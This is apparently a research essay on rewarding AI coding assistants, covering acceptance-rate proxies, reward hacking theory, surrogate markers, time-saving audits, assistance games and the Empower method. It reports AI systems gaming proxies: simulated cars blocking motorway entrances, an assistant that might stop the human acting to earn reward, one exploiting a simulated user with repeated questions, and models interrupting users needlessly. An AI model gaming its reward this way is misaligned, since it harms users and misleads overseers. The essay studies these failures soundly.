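RealHumanEval suggests that test results and time are only loosely related. On the HumanEval programming problems, CodeLlama-34b's chat version scored 19% higher than the smaller CodeLlama model, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. A higher score may still mean less time, but a company can't use the score to calculate how much time is saved.

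### Several measures with limits

Using several measures makes it harder for a model to improve one at the expense of the others. A company might train for retained characters but hold back a version if users hide more suggestions or wait longer for them. GitHub publishes three such measures for its next-edit model, comparing each release with the version it replaced. Multiplying the first two gives the implied change in the number of accepted suggestions.

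| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

Acceptance rate rose with each release, but for different reasons. The April release increased the number of accepted edits, the May release kept that number the same with fewer interruptions, and the November release removed about a quarter of the suggestions but lost a few accepted edits. All three could have saved time. Acceptance and hide rates both improved in April, yet the next release addressed complaints that developers were seeing too many suggestions.

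GitHub also regularly reviews its next-edit model's output and updates the grader used in training when it finds new kinds of unhelpful edits. Cursor corrected Composer's reward in much the same way. This approach works for problems that engineers can recognise in the output, and only after the model has begun to produce them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. If a company caps comments at 20% of suggested code, and comments raise the reward, training will push the model towards 20%. Adding measures also produces false alarms, and a team that gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a real one. If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of appearing to worsen when nothing has changed, at least one will do so about 40% of the time.

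### Limiting how far training goes

A company can also keep an imperfect reward and limit how far training on it changes the model. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea starting from a base policy, which here would be the assistant before training on acceptance. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the base policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

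By this definition, an assistant that saves 5 seconds per suggestion when it could have saved 20 is hacking its reward if the original saved 6, but not if the original saved 4.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in the true reward:

True gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows quickly if the new model often does things the original rarely did.

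Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Early in training, the proxy has risen by 0.4 and D is 0.5. The true reward must have risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. After more training, the proxy has risen by 0.6 but D is 1.2. The guaranteed minimum is now (0.6 − 0.72) / 0.8 = −0.15, so the theorem no longer rules out harm, even though the proxy is higher than before. A cautious company would have stopped earlier or subtracted a penalty for D from the reward during training.

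The guarantee is weak for a weak proxy, because the minimum is above zero only if the proxy gain is close to D, the most that the model's change in behaviour allows. The proxy gain must be at least 87% of D if r is 0.5, compared with 44% if r is 0.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars helped manage traffic. The true goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the motorway entrances, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everybody else waited. Total reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the best version of the penalty, it rose to −1,150, fairly close to the −930 from training on the true goal.

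The penalty achieved a similar share of the possible improvement in a simulation of insulin treatment, but only about a fifth in a simulation of pandemic policy. The penalty can therefore prevent a disaster and still miss most of the possible improvement.

These results use whichever penalty strength worked best for the true reward. Calculating the strength suggested by the theorem requires r, which a company can't calculate without measuring the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. So even a company that relies on the penalty needs some data on time saved.

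It also matters which changes the company penalises. Existing methods usually penalise changes in each action separately, which is enough when the model makes one suggestion and stops. In the insulin simulation, however, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. An agent that makes a slightly riskier decision at each of fifty steps could go wrong in a similar way. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations a model reaches as well as in its individual actions.

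### When the proxy improves and the outcome worsens

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They often judge a treatment by a surrogate marker, which they can measure sooner or more cheaply than the health outcome they care about. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. Later results showed no effect on patients' outcomes, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

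A worse problem is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker that predicts better health, yet harms health. This could also happen with a coding assistant. Suppose a new version writes neater code that programmers accept more often, but with small faults that take longer to repair. In both versions, an accepted suggestion spares the programmer 25 seconds of writing, and every suggestion takes 3 seconds to check.

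| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 40 |
| Writing avoided | 750 s | 1,000 s |
| Repairs | 150 s (5 s each) | 600 s (15 s each) |
| Checking | 300 s | 300 s |
| Time saved | 300 s | 100 s |

With either version, programmers who accept more suggestions save more time. An analyst with data from the old version would find that each acceptance saves 20 seconds, and would predict that the new version saves 40 × 20 − 300 = 500 seconds. The new version actually saves 100 seconds, so the company would lose 200 seconds instead of gaining the 200 it expected.

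*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher marker values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the marker, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same marker value. The example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a programmer who accepts 30 suggestions from the new version spends longer repairing them than one who accepts 30 from the old version. A company can't check the third condition with acceptance data alone.

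Checking it once isn't enough either. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can test such conditions only in a study that measures the outcome. Applying the result to a later study assumes that the marker and the outcome are still related in the same way. For a company that trains coding assistants, every new model is a new treatment, and training may have changed this relationship.

In ordinary product tests, a change rarely seems to have opposite effects in the short and long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities largely agreed on this. The exceptions tended to involve content quality. When Facebook switched off some penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait, the affected users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

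This is only partly reassuring for coding assistants. Most of these tests compared early and late effects on similar measures of activity, whereas acceptance and time saved are different things. People also designed the product changes, rather than finding them by searching thousands of possibilities for whatever raised the early measure. And code can look right but not work, just as content can attract clicks but disappoint people.

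### Combining short-term measures

Economists use a surrogate index to predict a slow outcome from several quick measures. A coding company could measure task time in one large study, fit a formula that predicts it from what the editor records, and apply that formula to later tests that are too short to measure time well.

In the example above, a formula based on acceptances alone wrongly ranks the new version above the old one. Accounting for the time programmers spend editing accepted code corrects the ranking. The corrected formula credits 25 seconds for each acceptance, then subtracts editing time and 3 seconds for each suggestion shown, which gives a net saving of 300 seconds for the old version and 100 for the new one.

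*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the standard method. People must be assigned to the versions randomly or as good as randomly. The short-term measures must capture every way in which the change affects the outcome, and they must predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new test. A bug that appears after the measurements end breaks the second assumption, and a model that behaves in new ways may break the third.

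The old data can also mislead, because a programmer with an easy task may both accept more suggestions and finish sooner. The formula will then count time saved by the easy task as time saved by acceptance. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes like this make the index overestimate long-term effects.

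Even so, the method can be useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case where the outcome was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* that a surrogate index built from 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clear successes after 63 days. Overall agreement can be high simply because most changes have no clear effect on either measure. The index also predicted an outcome from early values of that same outcome, which is easier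 than predicting time saved from acceptance.

An index is still a proxy, and training on it makes it a new target. A participant at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform that finds that engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises 7-day engagement in a way that has little to do with why the two were correlated.

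### Testing a proxy against real time

Checking whether a proxy works requires measuring the outcome too, at least occasionally. To do this, an assistant could generate every suggestion as usual and record its predicted chance of acceptance, but randomly withhold some. The company would then compare how long programmers took to finish the same kind of code with and without a suggestion.

Grouping the results by predicted acceptance would show where suggestions begin to save time. If showing suggestions with a 20% to 30% chance of acceptance doesn't make programmers faster, the assistant's threshold is too low.

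The assistant must withhold suggestions for the whole piece of code, because if it offers the withheld suggestion again a second later, the test measures only a one-second delay. The company should also count everyone in their assigned group, including people who ask for a suggestion by hand. In RealHumanEval, people were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one they had not, so those who ask are probably the ones who most need help.

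Withholding suggestions tests whether the current assistant's suggestions save time, but a company has to vary the model to test whether a reward improves the assistant. It could randomly assign tasks or programmers to different versions, then check whether the versions with higher rewards also lead to shorter task times. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) scores possible proxies similarly, using past A/B tests. A proxy's score rises when it and the long-term goal both change significantly in the same direction, and falls when they change in opposite directions.

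Comparing many small experiments can create a false relationship between acceptance and time saved. Suppose two versions of an assistant are identical, but one group happens to contain more people with easy tasks. That group accepts more suggestions and finishes sooner, so acceptance appears to predict time saved. Repeating this across a hundred experiments makes the pattern look convincing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each experiment's participants into two halves, and measuring the effect on the proxy (acceptance) in one half and the effect on the outcome (time saved) in the other. Chance differences in the proxy measurement are then independent of those in the outcome measurement.

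The company should also look at each kind of work separately. In RealHumanEval, people with AI were 26.3% faster on data manipulation but 11.4% slower on interview-style puzzles. Those figures are uncertain, but a reward that works on average could fail for one kind of work. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes auditing an existing proxy by looking for groups of users for whom it fails.

### How many tasks an audit needs

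Time is a noisy measure, so these tests need many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d seconds at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of task times, which was 153 seconds in RealHumanEval. At that value, detecting a 5% improvement (18 seconds) requires 15.7 × (153 / 18)², or about 1,130 tasks per group.

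This assumes that 153 seconds is the spread across separate tasks. Mozannar and colleagues don't make clear whether it is instead the spread across participants' averages, in which case the test needs about 1,130 people per group. Several tasks done by one person also provide less information than the same number done by different people, since some people are consistently faster.

Real tasks vary far more in length than those in RealHumanEval, which an experienced programmer could finish in under 20 minutes. Real ones can take anywhere from minutes to months. If the standard deviation of completion time were twice the average, detecting a 5% improvement would take about 25,000 tasks per group. A company with millions of users could run a test that large, but most researchers couldn't.

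Better design reduces the number of tasks needed. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long their tasks took. Adjusting for forecasts this accurate removes 36% of the variance, which would cut 1,130 tasks to about 730. A company could also time a smaller unit of work, such as a single function, but it would then miss later repairs. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds the same trade-off in other products, where the measures that respond most readily in a short test tend to be worse at detecting changes in the long-term goal.

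The same calculation shows why time is a poor reward for individual suggestions. If one suggestion saves 3 seconds on a task whose time has a standard deviation of 153 seconds, a company would need about 41,000 tasks with that kind of suggestion and as many without it to detect the saving. Cursor's training rounds take about two hours, so it would have replaced the model many times before it collected that much data.

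An audit is easier because it measures the combined effect of all the suggestions in a task and doesn't have to keep pace with training. A company could train a model with a reward for retained code and a penalty for checking, then each month randomly assign programmers to the current model or the one from a month earlier. If the reward has risen and tasks take less time, training can continue. If a test large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement shows none despite the higher reward, the company should return to the earlier model or change the reward before training further.

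## Training assistants on the user's goal instead of the user's approval

Richer measurements correct some of the faults in an acceptance reward, but they still score the assistant on how users respond, so it can raise its score by influencing those responses without being more useful. Two lines of research try to avoid this. One rewards the assistant for achieving the user's goal and treats the user's behaviour only as evidence of that goal. The other ignores the user's responses and trains the assistant to write whatever is predictable, then stop.

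### A shared goal that only the human knows

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models an assistant that can see a person's actions but not their goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes the same situation as a game between two cooperating players. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

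In each round, the human and the assistant both act and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the situation, their actions and the goal, θ (theta). The human knows θ, but the assistant knows only what has happened so far and how likely each goal was at the start. In programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass, and the reward could subtract the time the programmer spends.

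Pressing Tab earns nothing by itself in this game. It changes the code, which is worth something only if the change helps to achieve θ. It also gives the assistant evidence about θ, which Bayes' rule combines with what the assistant already believed:

P(θ given the action) ∝ P(the action given θ) × P(θ)

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that loads a settings file. If a setting is missing, the function could use a default value or stop with an error, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the programmer wants a default. The programmer then imports the project's error class. If 80% of programmers who want an error do this, and only 10% of those who want a default do, the chance of a default falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 16%.

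A model trained on acceptance could learn from the same clue, but only to predict which version the programmer will accept. If the programmer would accept either version, the clue makes no difference to the model's score.

### Asking, waiting or stopping early

Now suppose the programmer hasn't imported anything, so the chance of a default is still 60%. The part of the function that opens and reads the file would take the programmer 20 seconds to write, and the assistant is sure how to write it. The part that handles missing settings would take 30 seconds. Both versions of that part look reasonable, so the programmer will accept either, but the wrong one will take 100 seconds to find and fix later.

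Checking the whole function takes 5 seconds, 2 for the first part and 3 for the rest. Answering a question takes 6 seconds. If the assistant waits, the programmer's first 3 seconds of typing will reveal which version they want.

| What the assistant does | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| Suggests the whole function with a default | 50 − 5 − 0.4 × 100 = 5 s |
| Suggests only the first part | 20 − 2 = 18 s |
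| Asks, then suggests the whole function | 50 − 5 − 6 = 39 s |
| Suggests the first part, waits, then suggests the rest | 18 + 27 − 3 = 42 s |

Waiting is best here because the clue comes early. If the programmer had to write 20 seconds of code before the clue appeared, waiting would save only 25 seconds and the assistant should ask. If no clue came until the end and the question took more than 27 seconds of the programmer's time, perhaps by breaking their concentration, the assistant should suggest only the first part.

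The programmer accepts every suggestion in the table, so the acceptance rate doesn't discourage guessing. The count of accepted characters is higher for the whole function than for its first part, and neither measure rewards asking a question.

The programmer can also make the assistant's job easier. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that in the best solutions to these games, the human teaches by choosing actions partly because they are informative. For example, a programmer might write a test or a descriptive function name first.

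Assistance games are hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. For years researchers mostly studied tiny versions with about ten possible goals.

### Building houses from a hidden plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten block types, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the house and lose one for each incorrect change.

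PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did badly. The shared reward depended partly on the human's actions, and even a sensible guess by the assistant could lose a point. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Composer similarly learned to avoid risky edits.

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn what the human wanted and what to do about it from the same noisy score. Their method, also called AssistanceZero, separates the two. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and choose a good one. The network learns from the search's choices and, after a practice game, from the true plan.

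Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated human that had learned by imitating people. Working alone, the simulated human completed 70.8% of an unfamiliar house and placed or broke blocks 200 times. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed about 80% and the human's actions fell to 158. The best PPO assistant reached 74.1% with 191 human actions, after the researchers changed its reward to count only its own blocks. They warn that this change could be dangerous because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself. A coding company that rewards its assistant for the share of code it writes creates a similar incentive.

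Another assistant, built to resemble Copilot, learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, and acted only when it was confident. With a better simulated human, who needed 245 actions when working alone, this assistant reduced the number only to 240, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. An assistant that predicts the person's next action can take that action for them, but it doesn't plan how to divide the work. AssistanceZero does plan this, and dug out a foundation, for example, after seeing the human outline it.

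Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying orders: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert helper, and with a real expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the rest.

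This is good evidence that the approach can work with many possible goals. It is weaker evidence about programming, because the plan was exact and fixed, and the study counted actions instead of time. The study also didn't include an assistant trained on people's approval, which Laidlaw and colleagues thought would be difficult to build for this game.

### From blocks to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar method for training language models. Developers would collect descriptions of many tasks and give each one to a language model playing the user. The assistant would talk to this simulated user without seeing the description. At the end, another language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

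For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user. The assistant would then earn reward for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed, whereas a reward based on approval can favour bugs that mislead people. The tests would still be a proxy for the user's goal, because they can miss faults and don't measure the user's time.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to teach language models when to ask or wait. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to work out a person's full goal from a plan for stacking blocks. They identified the hidden parts well under half the time, and none of them asked a question. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models watched a simulated student solve problems, including finding bugs in code. The models stepped in on 90% of problems, on average less than a fifth of the way through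 the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. On brain teasers given to both models and human teachers, the teachers stepped in later and less often.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the assistance game to language models without retraining them. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might want and weigh each possibility against the conversation. It simulates answers to a possible question, estimates how much better the assistant could then act, and subtracts the effort of reading and answering. It asks the question only if the result is better than acting immediately. In the settings example, if waiting isn't an option, an answer raises the time saved from 18 seconds to 45, so the question is worth asking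 if reading and answering it takes less than 27 seconds.

In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In another test, on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer, as it should. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave them more time to think, apparently because they used the time to compose an answer.

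REVOIR has not yet been tested with real users. It also has no access to the true reward, so a language model scores each action against its own estimate of what the user wants.

### When the assistant misunderstands the user

The assistance game removes the incentive to win approval only if the assistant's assumptions about which goals are likely and how people behave are reasonable. If either set of assumptions is wrong, the assistant can act just as one trained on acceptance would.

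In the settings example, suppose the assistant wrongly estimates a 99% chance that the programmer wants a default. It will calculate that suggesting the whole function saves 50 − 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 44 seconds on average, more than asking or waiting would. It will therefore suggest the function without asking, and if the true chance is 60%, the programmer will save only 5 seconds on average.

An assistant with a wrong model of the programmer can end up treating acceptance as a measure of success again. Suppose the assistant assumes that people always accept what they want and accept only 5% of what they don't. When the programmer accepts the default, the assistant raises its estimate that they wanted it from 60% to 97%. But this programmer would have accepted either version, so the estimate should still be 60%. The assistant may then use defaults elsewhere in the project. *Corrigible Assistance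 in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an assistant infers from an action depends on its model of everything the human might have done.

To measure how much the model of the human matters, Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated humans and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants performed worst when trained with the two simulated humans that had learned simply to maximise the reward. These two completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The best training partners combined imitation of real people with planning, and completed about 26% in the same time.

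An assistant can also learn to exploit a simulated user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant that was rewarded for learning about a simulated user's hidden goal. Whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything else to add, the simulated user revealed the next part of the goal. The assistant learned to keep asking this instead of finding useful questions, until the developers made the simulated user stricter. Composer's excessive questions had a similar cause, although its users were real.

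Another difficulty is that programmers often don't have a complete goal. They may be exploring, or may change their minds when they see what is possible. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to open-ended goals that change during a conversation. This makes the game more realistic but gives the assistant more to infer.

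### Stopping where the code becomes unpredictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces Empower, a method that avoids inferring the user's goal and is much simpler than an assistance game. Empower takes an existing program, picks a random point in it, and measures how much of the following code a language model could have predicted. It trains the assistant to write that much and then stop.

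The method multiplies the probabilities that the language model gives to successive tokens and keeps the longest passage whose product stays above a threshold. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%, the product is 89% after four tokens and 54% after five. Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 80% in most of their simulations, so the assistant would learn to stop after the fourth token. The fifth token's low probability suggests that the programmer has a choice to make there.

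The name comes from empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens afterwards. If the next token is certain, writing it gives the programmer no influence, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If they have four equally likely choices and each leads to a different program, their empowerment is 2 bits. An assistant that writes the predictable code gets the programmer sooner to a point where their choice matters.

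Formally, the original definition uses the greatest influence that any pattern of behaviour could have. Ellis and colleagues use a version that Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, had developed, which depends on how the person actually behaves. It is the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text, or how much one tells you about the other. This is hard to calculate for real programs, so they approximate it:

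Empowerment ≤ uncertainty about the next token ≈ −log(probability of the token)

The approximation replaces influence with uncertainty, which is always at least as large. It then estimates the uncertainty from the one token the author wrote, using a language model's probabilities in place of the author's. Code that scores low probably gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant can safely write it. But a high score doesn't show that a choice matters, because the wording of a comment can be very hard to predict and still have no effect on the program.

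Empower needs no record of acceptances, simulated user or tests. In the experiments, it didn't use human-written code either. Google's Gemma model wrote the programs used for training, which were solutions to 4,138 competitive-programming problems.

### Counting what the programmer reads and writes

To compare assistants, Ellis and colleagues had a language model play the programmer. It accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. They measured how often it accepted suggestions and how often the finished program passed all its tests. They also introduced the discounted pass rate, which is zero for an incorrect program. For a correct one, it is:

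0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

Reading five suggested tokens therefore lowers the score as much as writing one. If a programmer writes a correct 300-token program alone, the score is 0.999^150, or 0.86. If an assistant shows them 400 tokens and they write only 120 themselves, the score rises to 0.90. If another assistant shows them 1,200 tokens and they write 100, the score is 0.84, which is lower than if they had worked alone.

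This measure is closer to time saved than acceptance is, because it includes checking. But it counts tokens instead of seconds, and Ellis and colleagues chose the weights themselves. It also gives correctness far more weight than effort. If 20% of programs are correct, a drop to 19% affects the measure about as much as having the programmer write 100 more tokens each time.

The results below come from simulations in which Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer. The baseline for Empower was the same assistant without this training, limited to ten tokens per suggestion.

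| Assistant | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved | Discounted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Empower | 31.7% | 28.2% | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten-token limit | 53.7% | 15.6% | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B, Empower | 48.8% | 21.8% | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-8B, ten-token limit | 59.2% | 19.8% | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-14B, Empower | 45.9% | 24.9% | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-14B, ten-token limit | 59.7% | 17.4% | 0.143 |

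In all three pairs, the programmer accepted more suggestions from the assistant that helped them solve fewer problems, although the difference in problems solved was small for Qwen3-8B. When Gemma played the programmer, acceptance was slightly higher with Empower. With the Llama assistant, for example, Gemma accepted 67.0% of suggestions with Empower and 64.9% with the length-limited version, but solved 17.6% of problems with Empower and 6.4% with the length-limited version.

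This is one of the clearest demonstrations that acceptance can rank assistants wrongly, but the simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Ellis and colleagues told the simulated programmer not to reject a suggestion for being short, which raises acceptance of short suggestions. The simulated programmer also couldn't change code it had already written, so every bug it accepted was permanent, while a real programmer could have fixed some of them. The published results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so it's unclear whether either assistant was better than none.

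### What eighteen programmers preferred

Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower with 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two short Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes on their problem without an assistant, then attempted it again for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One used Empower and the other was an untrained version limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

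Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more, a statistically significant preference. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

| | Empower | 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
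| Accepted suggestions per person | 17 | 21 |
| Characters shown per person | 9,100 | 27,400 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower than with the other assistant, but people accepted fewer suggestions in total. They deleted 26% fewer characters from each accepted Empower suggestion, but Empower's suggestions were also 47% shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length for each assistant, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other, and kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from the other. A company that counted retained characters would then have chosen the assistant that most participants liked less.

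That might have been a mistake. The other assistant showed people about 21 more characters to read for each extra character they kept. If reading five characters takes as long as writing one, the ratio used for tokens in the discounted pass rate, the extra reading took more time than the extra code saved. But people may have ignored many of the suggestions, in which case the longer ones could have saved more time.

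The study can't settle this because Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved the problem or how long they took. Participants had also spent 25 minutes on the problem beforehand, so they probably knew what they wanted to write, which tends to favour short suggestions. And although Empower doesn't train on approval, the main evidence for it from human users is that they preferred it and accepted its suggestions more often.

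### Is predictability a better proxy?

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for what the human wants. The main advantage of Empower over training on acceptance is that it learns from a fixed set of programs, so the assistant can't raise its training score by making bugs harder to notice, splitting a suggestion into pieces or finding users who accept everything. Choosing the longest predictable passage also reduces the bias towards fragments.

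But the time a suggestion saves depends on much more than whether it is predictable. If only the next two characters are predictable, Empower can still train the assistant to suggest them, even though a suggestion that short isn't worth checking. Common mistakes are also predictable, so if most programs in the training data don't handle an empty list, the assistant will learn to leave out that check. Programmers may also want help with a decision, but Empower trains the assistant to stop when they reach one.

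Choosing the threshold is another problem. Ellis and colleagues used about 80% in the simulations but only about 6% with real people, because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. At 6%, a suggestion could include three choices that are each as uncertain as a coin toss. So Empower still needs information about users to decide where to end a suggestion, and in this study that information was what they preferred.

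Laidlaw and colleagues' Copilot-like assistant also acted only when it could confidently predict the human's next step, and it saved just 5 of 245 actions. This is weak evidence against relying on predictability, because language models have seen vast amounts of code and can probably predict a programmer much better than that assistant could predict a builder.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximises empowerment can favour influence over things that don't matter to any goal the person might have. For example, suppose one coding tool offers 1,024 colour schemes but can produce only one program, while another has one colour scheme but can produce any of the four programs a programmer might want. The first gives the programmer 10 bits of influence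 and the second only 2, so maximising empowerment favours the first tool.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of how likely people are to achieve each goal they might have. In simulations of random environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. This mismatch is less of a risk for Empower than for an assistant that searches for ways to maximise empowerment, because Empower only imitates passages from existing programs. Training harder for empowerment could make the mismatch worse.

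An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one user's empowerment in simulated grids that contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. They give the example of a coding assistant whose suggested infrastructure changes break other developers' work. Time saved has the same weakness as an objective if a company counts only the user's time.

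An assistant could combine the two approaches. Empower needs little compute to find where the predictable code ends, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should do next. In the settings example, the assistant would write the part that reads the file and stop. It could then use a method like REVOIR to decide whether to ask about missing settings, guess, or wait for the programmer to type a few more characters.
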